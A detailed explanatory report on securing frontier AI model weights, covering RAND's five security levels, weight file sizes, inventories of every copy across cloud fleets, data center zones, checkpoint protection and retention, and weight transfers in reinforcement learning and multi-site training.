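# Protecting AI model weights across training clusters, checkpoints and worldwide serving

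## What model weights are and how their protection is graded

Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model. A training program adjusts them repeatedly until the model predicts text well, and by the end they encode nearly all of the model's abilities. In *Security*, a talk on guarding data centers, Thiergart (2025) describes weights as massive matrices. To answer a question, a computer turns the words into numbers, multiplies them by one matrix after another and turns the result back into words. Developers call this inference, or serving. The computer also needs the architecture, which specifies how many matrices there are and how they connect.

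The developer of a closed model sells its answers but keeps the file of weights private. Customers send requests over the internet to machines that the developer owns or rents. Protecting the weights means preventing anyone from stealing a copy of the file, because anyone who has it can run the model without the developer. Some developers publish their weights, and after that there is no reason to guard a copy.

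### What a thief gains

Building a frontier model costs far more than running one. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) cites training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, and puts the cost of running such a model at under half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is about three quarters of a word). Those prices are two years old, but the gap between them is why weights are worth stealing. A thief avoids the training bill, the data collection and the research, and needs only computing power and the model's architecture. RAND considers the architecture harder to keep secret than the weights because it is small and many engineers have to know it, and a thief might infer it from the structure of the weights file anyway.

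A developer cannot disable stolen weights the way it can cancel a stolen password, because the thief can run them on its own machines without relying on anything the developer controls. The theft may also go unnoticed, since copying leaves the original in place. RAND counts at least one case, arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly, and points to press reports about a Meta model in March 2023 and a Mistral model in January 2024. After a public leak, nobody can find and erase every download. If a government stole the weights and kept its copy secret, the developer could not reach that copy either.

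A stolen model loses value as newer ones overtake it. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore et al., 2026) compares weights with an AI company's other main secret, its training methods. A weight file gives the thief "immediate, deployable capability" with no further research. A stolen method is useful only to someone with the chips, data and engineers to apply it, but it can improve every later model. Weights are easier to defend because a company can gather them on a few guarded servers, whereas people know the methods and can leak them in conversation.

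The thief also escapes the developer's safeguards. Filters that check requests, logs that analysts search for abuse, and controls that limit or close accounts all run on the developer's servers, so a stolen copy runs without them. Developers also train models to refuse dangerous requests. This training is stored in the weights, but Thiergart points out that whoever holds the weights can remove it. A developer's finding that a model is safe to offer behind its filters therefore does not apply to a stolen copy.

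### How large the file is

The size of a weight file follows from two numbers, the count of parameters (a parameter is one learned number) and the space that each one takes up:

**size in bytes = number of parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8**

Take an illustrative model with 2 trillion parameters.

| Bits per parameter | Bytes per parameter | Size of the file |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2 | 4 terabytes (TB) |
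| 8 | 1 | 2 TB |
| 4 | 0.5 | 1 TB |

Engineers call the 8-bit and 4-bit files quantized versions. They round each number more coarsely, which loses some accuracy but saves memory and money. Quantized files are harder to protect because they are smaller. A thief has to move only a quarter as much data to steal the 4-bit version as the 16-bit one. Even so, a terabyte is a lot of data to move unnoticed. RAND treats the size of frontier models as an advantage for defenders, and a cap on outgoing data can work only because the models are so large.

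We can check the formula against a published model. *Kimi K3*, Moonshot AI's description of a Chinese model whose weights anyone can download, gives 2.8 trillion parameters in a 4-bit format. The formula yields 1.4 TB, and the real file is somewhat larger because the format adds a shared scaling factor to each small block of numbers. Kimi K3 uses only 104 billion parameters for any one token, but the next token may use different ones, so the file must include all 2.8 trillion and the machine must have them all available. Moonshot AI trained the model with 4-bit rounding from the fine-tuning stage onward, so the 4-bit file is the finished model, not a reduced copy. The hardware is a modest obstacle for a thief. The listing names a Dell server with Nvidia's B300 chips as compatible, which is far more powerful than a home computer but which a company or government could easily afford.

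The example has to be illustrative because the leading closed developers do not disclose parameter counts. Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, estimated them from how well each model answers questions about obscure facts, and put OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 9.7 trillion parameters, with a margin of about a factor of three in either direction. Benjamin and Lawrence, in a forum post, reran Li's code, removed ambiguous questions, corrected a scoring inconsistency and got about 1.5 trillion. They take the gap as a sign that the method is fragile and do not claim that their own figure is correct. At 16 bits per parameter, the two estimates correspond to files of roughly 19 TB and 3 TB. The largest openly published models include DeepSeek V4 Pro, with 1.6 trillion parameters, and Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion, so 2 trillion is a reasonable size for the example.

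### From pretraining to retirement

Weights begin as random numbers. During pretraining, thousands of accelerators (chips specialized for the arithmetic involved) process an enormous amount of text, and after each batch the training program adjusts the weights slightly to improve the model's predictions. No accelerator can hold a 4 TB model, so each stores a part of it. The program periodically saves a checkpoint, a snapshot from which the run can restart after a failure. A late checkpoint is close to the finished model, so it needs much the same protection.

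In post-training, developers train the raw predictor further on worked examples and graded attempts so that it follows instructions, solves longer problems and declines harmful requests. They usually produce many candidate versions. A thief who took the weights from before this stage would have little safety training to remove.

Staff, and sometimes outsiders, then test the model by measuring what it can do and trying to make it misbehave. Some tests only involve sending it requests, but others, such as retraining it to check for hidden abilities, require access to the weights.

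To serve a model, software loads its weights onto replicas, each a group of accelerators with a full working copy. Each replica can answer a limited number of people at once, so a popular model needs many replicas, which together form its serving fleet. The developer shuts down the fleet when it retires the model, but archived copies of the weights may remain, and they work as well as they did at release.

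RAND groups the places where weights are stored or used into five environments: training, research, the developer's internal use, public access over the internet, and installation at another organization that runs the model itself. In May 2025, Thiergart said that researchers still sometimes kept weights on their own laptops, though this was becoming less common.

### Five levels, five kinds of attacker

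A developer that calls its weights "secure" tells an outsider very little unless it also says which attackers they are secure against. RAND therefore defined five classes of attacker and matched a security level (SL) to each. In the table, the scale of each operation comes from RAND's definitions, which Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reprint.

| Level | Attacker it is meant to stop | Rough scale of the operation |
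|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professional hackers who take easy opportunities | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an employee with access |
| SL4 | Routine operations by leading state hacking groups and intelligence agencies | 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million, with state support |
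| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 experts, several years, up to $1 billion, with infrastructure built over decades |

An insider is a person with legitimate access to the systems that hold weights. The fourth row covers "routine" operations, and RAND estimates that the top cyber powers can each run more than a hundred of these a year. RAND is less confident about SL5 than about the lower levels. It says a system at SL1 to SL4 "can likely thwart" all or most of its attackers, while one at SL5 "could plausibly be claimed" to do so.

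To decide what each level requires, RAND listed 38 ways of getting at weights, from stolen passwords to armed break-ins. Experts scored how feasible each was for each class of attacker, on a scale from 1 to 5. RAND then assigned each countermeasure to the lowest level whose attacker scored above 1, and made adjustments after further rounds of consultation. The levels are cumulative. SL2 keeps the weights only on servers. SL3 adds a program against insider threats and software that lets staff use the weights without being able to copy them freely. SL4 moves the critical protections into hardware, and SL5 completely disconnects the stored weights from outside networks. An attacker must get through two independent layers of defense at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5.

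RAND offers these lists as benchmarks and says explicitly that they are not a compliance regime. The experts behind them agreed much more about the lower levels than the upper ones, which are better read as informed judgment than as measurement. Opinions on SL4 and SL5 ranged from thinking the SL3 measures would stop anyone to thinking no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation.

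It is also uncertain where companies stand on the scale, because they do not publish their levels. RAND wrote in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5. In May 2025, Thiergart personally estimated that most frontier developers were finishing SL2 and moving into SL3, with perhaps a few starting on SL4 and some well below the rest. That estimate is now a year and a half old.

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, March 2026) is a first draft standard for SL5, the top level. The SL5 Task Force, the nonprofit group behind the draft, works with security staff from AI companies, government specialists and data center operators. The draft sets out what developers must start early, such as special buildings and chip features, to keep the option of reaching SL5 by 2028 or 2029.

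### Encryption in three states

Several of these levels use encryption, each for a different purpose. Encryption at rest scrambles the weights on a disk so that someone who takes the disk can't use them without the key. Encryption in transit scrambles the weights before they leave one machine and unscrambles them at the next, so a wiretap between the two captures only unreadable data. Encryption in use, or confidential computing, keeps the weights readable only inside an isolated part of the hardware. That part receives the key after providing an attestation, which is a signed report of the software it is running.

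RAND asks for a best effort at the first of these from SL1, adds the second at SL2 and adds the third only at SL4. The third is the hardest because chips have to compute on unencrypted numbers. In confidential computing, according to the security company Irregular, the model runs on unencrypted weights inside a protected environment, and security depends on keeping everyone else out, including the machine's owner. Most of RAND's experts saw this as the best next step for weight security, but in mid-2024 RAND judged it not yet ready for production.

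### Why protection and use pull apart

RAND warns that one extra, less secure copy can undo an otherwise comprehensive defense, because an attacker needs only one way in. Each added copy and each added person with access therefore increases the risk, as does frequent change, since new code can bring new flaws. A security team free to choose would limit copies, access and the pace of changes to the surrounding systems.

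Training and selling a model, however, tend to spread its weights across more places. Customers expect quick answers at any hour, which takes many replicas, and one supplier may not have enough chips. elsiejang1's *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads* reports that Anthropic became the first frontier developer with partnerships across all three major cloud companies in November 2025, and that it trains and runs its models on chips from Amazon, Google and Nvidia. These chips differ in their security designs, and an attacker could steal the weights by breaching only the least secure place that holds them.

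Experts also disagree about how many people should have access to the weights. Some of RAND's experts insisted that weights cannot be secure unless that number falls to the low tens, while others called such a cut unnecessary, infeasible or unjustified. RAND sees a partial solution in tools that let engineers work with a model without being able to read out the file. Strict controls can also slow development. The draft SL5 standard requires all code to be tested and signed before it runs next to the most sensitive weights, which is a heavy burden for a team that revises its training software every day.

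How severe the conflict is depends partly on where a developer's money comes from. Thiergart and colleagues expect that, as AI begins to automate AI research, more of a frontier model's value will come from use inside the company and less from customers. A developer could then lose less revenue by restricting public access, though its own researchers would still want many copies running. In 2025, Thiergart asked whether developers could continue serving models to customers at SL5 at all. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes a design for purpose-built facilities that would serve models at that level, which would confine the most sensitive weights to those facilities.

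## Making an inventory of every copy

A developer cannot protect a copy of the weights it has forgotten, so its first task is to list every place where weights exist. The list should record who owns each machine, which people and programs can access the weights there, and what level of security each copy needs. It goes out of date quickly because training runs, new customers and hardware failures create copies every day.

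The inventory should include the finished file, checkpoints, quantized files and versions that the developer has trained further for a particular task. It should also include fragments of the weights. RAND warns that a quarter of a model's weights might be enough to give a thief dangerous capabilities, because many large models consist of partly separate components.

Staff can then build the list by identifying every program that writes weights, such as training, conversion and deployment software, and recording where each one puts its output. They can also search the company's storage for weights missing from the list, since people make copies outside the official software. At SL2, RAND asks for this search at regular intervals unless the developer has a mechanism that prevents unapproved copies.

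The search can compare fingerprints, which are short codes computed from a file's contents. Identical files have the same fingerprint, but a quantized version has a different one, so the conversion software must register each new file it makes. Size is another clue, but developers often split a model into hundreds of smaller files, in which case the search has to add up the file sizes in whole folders.

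A few lines of such a register might look like this. The entries are invented.

| Copy | Owner of the machine | Who can reach it | Required level | When to delete it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serving replica | Cloud company | Serving software; engineers with approval | SL3 | When the replica shuts down |
| File in a regional store | Cloud company | Deployment software; storage administrators | SL3 | When the region stops serving the model |
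| Late checkpoint | Developer | Training software; training team | SL3 | When the run no longer needs it |
| Debugging snapshot | Developer | Everyone with access to a shared folder | SL3 | Overdue |

The required security level depends on what the model can do, so all four copies need the same one. The snapshot needs SL3 but sits in a shared folder, so someone must delete or move it. The third column should also include people with indirect access, because RAND treats editing the code that can access weights, or the settings that protect them, as seriously as opening the file.

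### Copies that are easy to miss

Many copies are by-products of ordinary work. A server may keep the weights on its own disk so that it can restart without downloading terabytes again. Each region may have a store that supplies nearby servers. When a program running a model crashes, the operating system may save the contents of its memory to disk for engineers to examine, and this memory dump can contain unencrypted weights. Engineers also take snapshots deliberately when debugging. An abandoned experiment may leave behind a full set of weights whose owner has moved to another project.

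RAND lists such copies as a separate route to theft and gives examples from other industries. Attackers accessed Uber's user data through database backups in a less secure environment used for non-production work. A thief stole a laptop on which a US Department of Veterans Affairs employee had kept records of 17.5 million people. In 2023, Microsoft accidentally exposed 38 terabytes of confidential data, including backups of employees' computers, through an access token that granted more access than its creator intended. The exposed data was more than nine times the size of the 4 TB model in the earlier example. None of these cases involved the weights of a frontier model, but the same mistakes could expose them.

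### Where weights sit inside a data center

A map of the data center makes the search more systematic. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, July 2026), a draft for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST SP 800-239), provides one that divides the computers into four zones.

The computing zone contains the accelerators, which hold weights in high-bandwidth memory packaged with the chip. A serving accelerator reads the weights repeatedly as it produces tokens. During training, fast links between machines carry parameter updates and checkpoints. Weights can also remain in an accelerator's memory after a job ends. If nobody clears that memory properly, the next customer on shared hardware may be able to read what remains. RAND cites a flaw of this general kind, made public in January 2024, that let one program read another's data from an accelerator's memory.

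In the storage zone, weights may be on local disks, in shared file systems or in object storage, which holds huge numbers of files cheaply and is often used for backups. Operators keep data in faster or slower storage depending on how often they need it, so the same file may exist in several places within one building.

The access zone connects the site to the outside. Customers' requests and the answers to them pass through an AI gateway, but weights should never do so. When a site receives a model or sends one out, the weights pass through data transfer nodes, which are machines that move large files between the site and external storage. Guo and Tomlinson note that some high-security sites can cap the speed of these transfers.

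Administrators configure and monitor everything else from the management zone. This zone doesn't need to hold weights, but it controls machines that hold them. Each server has a baseboard management controller, a separate processor that lets staff restart the server or replace its low-level software remotely. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, from the research group Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, points out that stolen weights can leave through the management network as well as the main one. The register should therefore count management accounts among those that can reach the weights. It should also include AI agents, which Guo and Tomlinson regard as insiders because the agents act autonomously.

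The NIST draft covers only the computing environment and leaves the building, its power and cooling, and its staff to a related project. A failed disk waiting in a repair room is outside all four zones but may still contain weights. RAND mentions several companies that disposed of hard drives without properly destroying the data on them.

### What existing standards leave out

Guo and Tomlinson conclude that AI data centers have no established security standards of their own, so a developer has no AI-specific standard from which to take its inventory rules. The Foundation for American Innovation came to a similar view in February in *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026), after surveying the most widely used general standards, including NIST's catalogs of controls and the international standard ISO/IEC 27001. It found them sound for the ordinary data centers they were written for,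 but poorly matched to training clusters.

For an inventory, the most important gap in these standards is that they do not define weights, checkpoints and training runs as critical data. A company could keep an otherwise good asset list and pass its audit without ever counting its checkpoints.

Other gaps make unlisted copies harder to notice. Traditional defenses inspect traffic entering or leaving a site, but most traffic in a training cluster runs between machines inside it, over links with no inspection points. Ordinary monitoring tools may not keep up with the volume. The Foundation for American Innovation also found no common vocabulary for incidents such as weight theft, which makes it hard for companies to compare experiences. Until a dedicated standard exists, the foundation recommends starting from NIST's controls for high-impact systems and documenting where they do not fit. It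 also recommends especially strong protection for checkpoint stores and management networks.

These findings come from comparing documents with a typical training site, so they show what an audit could overlook but give little evidence of what companies do in practice. The foundation also studied only sites that one company owns and uses solely for training, and it expects serving and shared ownership to complicate matters greatly. The draft standard by Thiergart and colleagues covers AI data centers, but only at SL5. IAPS, which drew on 21 experts, wants governments to start with a baseline of current good practice and add stricter levels later.

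### How far one developer's machines are spread

The prospectus Anthropic filed for its stock market listing in October 2026 gives an unusually detailed view of where a frontier developer does its computing. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company has added a series of deals with SpaceX to its partnerships with the three major cloud companies, Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Anthropic now uses AMD accelerators along with chips from Amazon (Trainium), Google (TPUs) and Nvidia. Its own software assigns work to particular chips at particular cloud companies. A copy of the weights must already be in every place where that software sends a request for Claude, Anthropic's model.

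Anthropic is also setting up data centers under its own program, Anthropic Direct, in which it will lease the capacity while other companies provide the buildings and power and manage the sites. The inventory may therefore need more than one "owner" column, because the building, the chips and the site's operations can each belong to a different company, and each company may have staff who can touch the machines. A later section covers that risk.

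The list of hosts changes fast. In November 2025, Anthropic announced custom-built data centers in Texas and New York with Fluidstack (Anthropic, 2025). Hsiao (2026) reports in *Anthropic's scramble for compute is reshaping how AI labs finance their chips* that Anthropic signed a $10 billion agreement in August 2026 with Volta Infra, then a seven-month-old startup. Anthropic made $517 billion in compute deals in 11 months, according to the headline of The Information's *How Anthropic Clinched $517 Billion in Compute Deals in 11 Months*. Martindale (2026) reports in *Anthropic co-designing custom AI inference chips to bypass costly Nvidia GPUs* that Anthropic is helping to design an inference chip, which may add a fifth kind of chip. A new chip type often needs its own converted version of the weights, which means more files to track.

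OpenAI once described a much simpler arrangement. VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights* quotes its October 2023 statement that it did not distribute the weights of its proprietary, unreleased models outside the company and its partner Microsoft. That statement is now three years old, which is too old to base an inventory on.

The developer has to use its own deployment records to count the cloud regions that hold its weights. Contracts do not include this number. A public list of regions where customers can buy access is not enough either, because a cloud company can accept a request in one region and process it in another.

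### Counting the copies in a large fleet

IAPS describes frontier developers' clusters as having hundreds of thousands of chips. As an illustration, if a developer serves one model on 200,000 accelerators and each replica needs 32 of them, the inventory would have to cover 6,250 replicas.

**200,000 accelerators ÷ 32 per replica = 6,250 live copies**

The number of copies depends heavily on how many accelerators each replica uses. With 8 per replica there would be 25,000 copies, and with 64 there would be 3,125.

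Local disks and regional stores hold additional copies. We assume that the servers in each replica share one copy on disk, and that the developer has stores in 20 regions, each holding the model in three formats.

| Where the weights are | Illustrative assumption | Copies |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerator memory | 200,000 ÷ 32 | 6,250 |
| Local disks | One per replica | 6,250 |
| Regional stores | 20 regions × 3 formats | 60 |
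| Total | | 12,560 |

Some of these copies are easier to steal than others. In a replica of the 4 TB model, each accelerator holds only about 125 GB, a thirty-second of the whole, and normally loses it when the power goes off. A regional store holds the complete file in one place and keeps it through a power cut. The 60 stored files may therefore deserve more attention than the 6,250 live copies.

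The table also leaves out research. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) estimates that less than a third of the $8.9 billion Anthropic spent on computing in the first half of 2026 went to serving customers, and that most went to research and development. Spending is not proportional to the number of copies, because one training run can occupy thousands of accelerators. Still, a developer that lists only its serving fleet would miss the part of the company where people experiment most and stray copies are most likely.

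### What it can mean to centralize

RAND advises developers to gather all copies onto a limited number of systems with controlled access and monitoring, and considers this a prerequisite for many other defenses. At SL3, it asks for a small number of centrally managed locations. Training, research and production may each have their own copy, but several people, including a senior executive such as the chief information security officer, must approve any new copy of the full weights. At most 20 people may have the ability to make one.

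An operator with 6,250 replicas cannot follow that advice if every replica counts as a new copy. Guo and Tomlinson write that hardware in the largest AI data centers fails daily and sometimes hourly, and a replica that fails has to load its weights again. If each replica restarted once a month, the fleet would load about 208 new copies a day, too many requests for anyone to review carefully.

RAND's wording allows one approval to cover a predetermined number of copies, so executives would not have to approve each copy separately. They could approve a model version, a site and a ceiling, such as 400 replicas in one region. Software would then start and stop replicas below the ceiling, taking the weights only from the regional store, which would accept files only from one central store. People would make a handful of decisions a month. The software that starts replicas should not be able to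 raise its own ceiling, because anyone who took control of it could then make as many copies as they liked.

This arrangement centralizes decisions but leaves the machines where they are. An attacker can still choose among thousands of servers in many buildings. Each cloud company also has its own storage and access systems, which must all send records to the same register. To give attackers fewer buildings to target, the developer would have to serve the model from fewer of them, as RAND proposes for the most sensitive models.

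### Signs that an inventory is wrong

Bills are a good check on the inventory because the people who prepare them have no stake in it. Suppose the developer pays for 200,000 serving accelerators, but the register lists only 5,900 replicas, each using 32 accelerators. Those replicas account for 188,800 accelerators, which leaves 11,200 unexplained. These may be idle or broken, or running a model that nobody listed. Storage bills allow the same comparison in terabytes.

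Logs can expose other errors. A machine needs a key to load encrypted weights, so a key request from a machine that is not in the register suggests an unlisted copy. So does a transfer of several terabytes that matches no approved deployment. After the developer retires a model, no machine should request its keys.

Some warning signs are in the register itself. Entries may name an owner who has left the company, or the list of hosts may have stayed the same for months while the developer signed new contracts. A register with no memory dumps or abandoned experiments is also suspicious, since a large research organization almost certainly has some. Guo and Tomlinson argue that models and storage in AI data centers change too often for periodic audits to work well, and call for automatic, real-time logging instead.

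Finally, inspectors can examine servers at random. With eight accelerators per server, the illustrative fleet has 25,000 servers. If 1 percent of them hold an unlisted copy, checking 300 servers gives about a 95 percent chance of finding at least one copy (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95). If only one server in the fleet holds one, the chance falls to 1.2 percent.

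## Protecting checkpoints and training runs that span several sites

During a training run, the training program saves a checkpoint every few minutes or hours, and each one is another copy of the weights to protect. Saving less often would leave fewer copies to protect, but hardware fails so often that a long run could not finish without frequent saves.

### Why long runs save so often

Thousands of accelerators train a model in lockstep, so one faulty part can stop them all. Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 GPUs (graphics processors, the most common kind of accelerator). It counted 419 unexpected failures in 54 days, about one every three hours, according to 2024 figures repeated in *MoFa* (2025).

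Machines have since become more reliable, but cluster size has grown faster than reliability has improved. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) describes a Meta job on about 32,000 GPUs that had 2.3 interruptions a day per 1,000 servers. The Llama 3 rate was about 3.8, assuming eight GPUs per server. At 100,000 GPUs, Salpekar and colleagues expect a failure every 18 minutes. Restarting the whole job takes up to 10 minutes, which leaves only 44 percent of the time for training. Other estimates put failures further apart. Scaling up the 32,000-GPU job in proportion gives one every 50 minutes, and Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026), a study of a 504-GPU cluster, cites an estimate of 30 minutes.

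Developers balance two costs when they decide how often to save. Each save briefly pauses the run, and each failure destroys the work done since the last save. A standard formula, the Young/Daly model, gives the interval that wastes the least time:

**best interval = √(2 × length of one save × average time between failures)**

| Cluster | Time between failures | Best interval if a save takes 18 seconds |
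|---|---|---|
| 504 GPUs (Lablup) | 56 hours | 45 minutes |
| 16,384 GPUs (Llama 3) | 3.1 hours | 11 minutes |
| 100,000 GPUs (Salpekar and colleagues) | 18 minutes | 3 minutes |

The 18 seconds is Lablup's estimate for its own cluster, and a larger model may need longer. In practice, runs save less often than the formula suggests. The 504-GPU cluster saved a checkpoint every 2.2 hours for most of its run and lost an average of 59 minutes of work per failure. Meta's newer system writes to remote storage every 100 steps of about 20 seconds each, or roughly every 33 minutes. It can wait that long because a failed group of machines normally copies its state from a healthy group. The system needs the stored checkpoint only when the whole job restarts.

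### What a checkpoint contains

A checkpoint that can restart training is several times larger than the model itself. It also holds the optimizer state, which consists of running averages that the training program uses to decide how far to move each weight. In a common setup, each parameter takes 14 bytes: 2 for the 16-bit weight, 4 for a more precise copy of it, and 4 for each of two running averages. For the illustrative model from earlier:

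**2 trillion parameters × 14 bytes = 28 TB**

Measurements come close to this. Lablup found that each save of a model with 102 billion parameters wrote 1,295 GB, or 12.7 bytes per parameter. The cluster's storage took in about 40 GB a second during saves. At that speed, saving 28 TB would take nearly 12 minutes. *FFTrainer* (2025) attributes infrequent saving to the size of checkpoints and the limited speed of storage networks.

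The optimizer state makes a checkpoint larger but not much harder to steal, because a thief who only wants to run the model can take just the 4 TB of 16-bit weights, a seventh of the 28 TB total. With the whole checkpoint, the thief could also continue training from where the developer stopped.

### Following one checkpoint

A checkpoint starts in accelerator memory, where each chip holds a slice of the model. The training program can read that slice, and so can anyone who can change the program or take control of the server. The main protections are running only reviewed, signed code and, where the chips support it, using confidential computing. Slices also travel between machines during training, and those links are not always encrypted by default. Amazon Web Services lets SageMaker customers turn on this encryption for training jobs, but warns that it can increase the cost of some of them.

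To save a checkpoint, each server copies its slice into main memory and writes it to storage from there. In Meta's system, when a group of machines fails, its replacements fetch the latest state from the main memory of healthy machines over HTTP, the protocol that web browsers use. Every server in the run can then send out part of the weights on request, so each must verify the requester's identity. The developer can give every machine a certificate that expires with the run, encrypt the connection and clear the memory when the job ends.

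Many systems then write the slice to a local disk for speed and copy it to shared storage in the background. Server administrators can read that disk, and so can a technician who removes it. Encryption at rest protects the slice if the key is kept elsewhere, and the software should delete the slice once the upload is complete. Deletion can't be the only safeguard, because drives can fail. Salpekar and colleagues counted 30 interruptions from failed solid-state drives and describe a firmware bug that left drives in read-only mode. Overwriting can't wipe a read-only drive, so encryption has to protect its contents until someone destroys the drive.

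The slices come together in object storage, often the first place where a single stolen password could expose the whole model. The possible readers include storage administrators, backup software, the cloud company and any job with overly broad permissions. The Foundation for American Innovation describes a checkpoint as both a recovery mechanism and a portable copy of the model. It found that existing standards don't adequately cover access to checkpoints or their integrity, meaning assurance that nobody has altered them. The foundation does not prescribe a design, but ordinary storage security offers several suitable tools:

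- **Separate keys.** Each checkpoint has its own encryption key, held in a service that the storage administrators don't run. They can copy the file but cannot read it.
- **Narrow permissions.** Object storage has two basic operations, putting a file in and getting it out. Training software normally needs only the first, and can receive the second when it restarts.
- **Signing.** The training program attaches a code that only it can produce, and software refuses to load a checkpoint whose code does not match.
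- **Write-once storage.** The store refuses to change or delete a file before a set date, even for an administrator. This stops an intruder from replacing the weights or erasing weeks of work.
- **Expiry.** Software deletes each checkpoint on a date fixed when it was saved, unless someone gives a reason to keep it.

A signature on a checkpoint proves only that the file has not changed since the training program signed it. In one case at Meta, a faulty machine corrupted 32 consecutive parameters out of 2 trillion during training. A signature on a checkpoint containing those damaged weights would still have been valid.

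Evaluation jobs read the checkpoint next to measure the model's progress, which involves more teams and sometimes another cluster. These jobs don't need the optimizer state, so they should receive a smaller file containing only the weights. Their key should open only that checkpoint and expire after a few hours, and they should not have write permission. Diagnostic tools also read checkpoints. Meta repeats short training runs on different machines and compares the resulting checkpoints to find machines that make calculation errors. If the runs are exactly reproducible, comparing the checkpoints' fingerprints would work equally well, and the tool would never have to open the weights.

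A few checkpoints eventually go to a long-term archive, which needs its own keys and a much shorter list of people and systems allowed to read it. A later section covers archives.

### How many checkpoints to keep

A 90-day run that saves a checkpoint every hour produces 2,160 checkpoints, and the retention rule determines how many of them remain for a thief to steal.

| Rule | Checkpoints left after 90 days | Storage |
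|---|---|---|
| Keep everything | 2,160 | 60 petabytes (PB) |
| Keep the last five and one a day | 95 | 2.7 PB |
| The same, but only the weights of the daily ones | 95 | 0.5 PB |
| Keep the last three | 3 | 0.08 PB |

The second rule removes more than 95 percent of the copies. The third saves much more storage but leaves just as many models to steal. The last comes from *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), which recommends deleting older checkpoints automatically.

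Some operators keep many of their checkpoints. Lablup recorded 523 checkpoint saves in 55 days, while stored data grew from 450 to 963 TB, mainly because checkpoints accumulated. The increase equals the size of about 390 complete saves.

Researchers have good reasons to keep old checkpoints. Some faults are discovered late, and Salpekar and colleagues report that finding the cause of corrupted calculations took from several hours to several days. If the developer has deleted the checkpoints from just before the fault, it must go back to an earlier one or start again. Keeping daily rather than hourly checkpoints could mean repeating up to 24 more hours of training, which on 100,000 GPUs is as much as 2.4 million GPU-hours. Researchers also use old checkpoints to find out when a model acquired an ability or an unwanted behavior, and to start new experiments from the middle of a run. They can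 still answer most such questions with daily checkpoints, but less precisely. After the run, the developer could keep only one checkpoint a week, which would leave about 13.

Write-once storage makes checkpoints harder to delete, but if each checkpoint is encrypted with its own key, destroying that key immediately makes the checkpoint and any forgotten encrypted backups unreadable. Software can destroy keys on a set schedule. Anyone who can destroy keys can also destroy the run, so destroying a key early should require two people.

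An assessor can check this without seeing any weights. In the example, the store should hold 95 checkpoints, so finding 400 would mean that the rule is not being followed. The assessor can also pick an expired checkpoint and ask staff to open it. If they succeed, a key or an unencrypted copy has survived.

### Why reinforcement learning moves weights constantly

During pretraining, most checkpoints go into storage and stay there. But reinforcement learning, the part of post-training in which a model attempts tasks and learns from graded results, repeatedly sends complete sets of weights between machines. *WeightBridge* (2026) describes a cycle in which generating machines run the current model to produce attempts, and training machines score the attempts, adjust the weights and send the new version back to the generating machines.

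According to *fabric-lib* (2025), 256 training GPUs can send new weights for a trillion-parameter model to 128 generating GPUs in 1.3 seconds, compared with tens to hundreds of seconds for existing software. Other steps often take longer than the network transfer. In *FlashNext-RL* (2026), about 260 GB of weights goes to six copies of the model after every step. Sending the data to one machine takes about 0.7 seconds, but the whole update takes 15 to 18 seconds because the software must also gather, convert and load the weights.

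All this legitimate traffic could easily hide a theft. Suppose the illustrative model, in its 2 TB 8-bit form, goes to 50 generating replicas after each of 1,000 updates:

**2 TB × 50 replicas × 1,000 updates = 100 PB**

One stolen copy would add 0.002 percent to that total, so an alarm based on volume inside the cluster would probably miss it. Checking where each transfer is going works better. At the start, the system in *fabric-lib* makes a fixed plan of which training GPU sends which weights to which generating GPU. Security software could block any transfer outside the plan. It would have to record transfers at the sending end or in the network, because the receiving machine's software isn't involved in them.

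Other designs expose the weights in different places. The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) describes sending weights directly between GPUs, bypassing main memory and object storage, which leaves fewer places to guard. In *RLBoost* (2025), each training machine keeps a full copy of the weights in main memory, and generating machines pull it whenever they join. The generating machines run on cheap cloud capacity that the provider can reclaim at any time. Because the set of recipients isn't fixed, the system should require an attestation from each new machine before releasing the weights.

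### Training in several places at once

The largest training runs have outgrown single buildings, which *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters* (Shilov, 2026) attributes to limits on power and cooling. Meta connects neighboring buildings but keeps each replica of the model inside one, because data takes 30 times as long to travel between GPUs in different buildings as between GPUs in one rack. The replicas exchange gradients, which are proposed changes to the weights, so an eavesdropper on the links between buildings would capture those changes but not the weights themselves. Someone who also had a checkpoint and all the later gradients could, in principle, work out the newer weights, so the links still need encryption.

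Other operators join sites that are farther apart. Guo and Tomlinson describe how Microsoft connects data centers in different places with dedicated optical fiber to train one model together. *WhiteFibre launches cross-data-centre AI supercluster* (Lagonsin, 2026) describes a commercial service that presents two data centers 83 kilometers apart as one cluster. QTS owns the buildings and Zayo supplies the fiber, so a customer's training traffic depends on at least three companies.

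Google DeepMind has reduced how much the sites need to communicate. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) reports that the company trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four US regions, over links of 2 to 5 gigabits per second. In a simulation with eight data centers, the method needed 0.84 gigabits per second, compared with 198 for conventional training.

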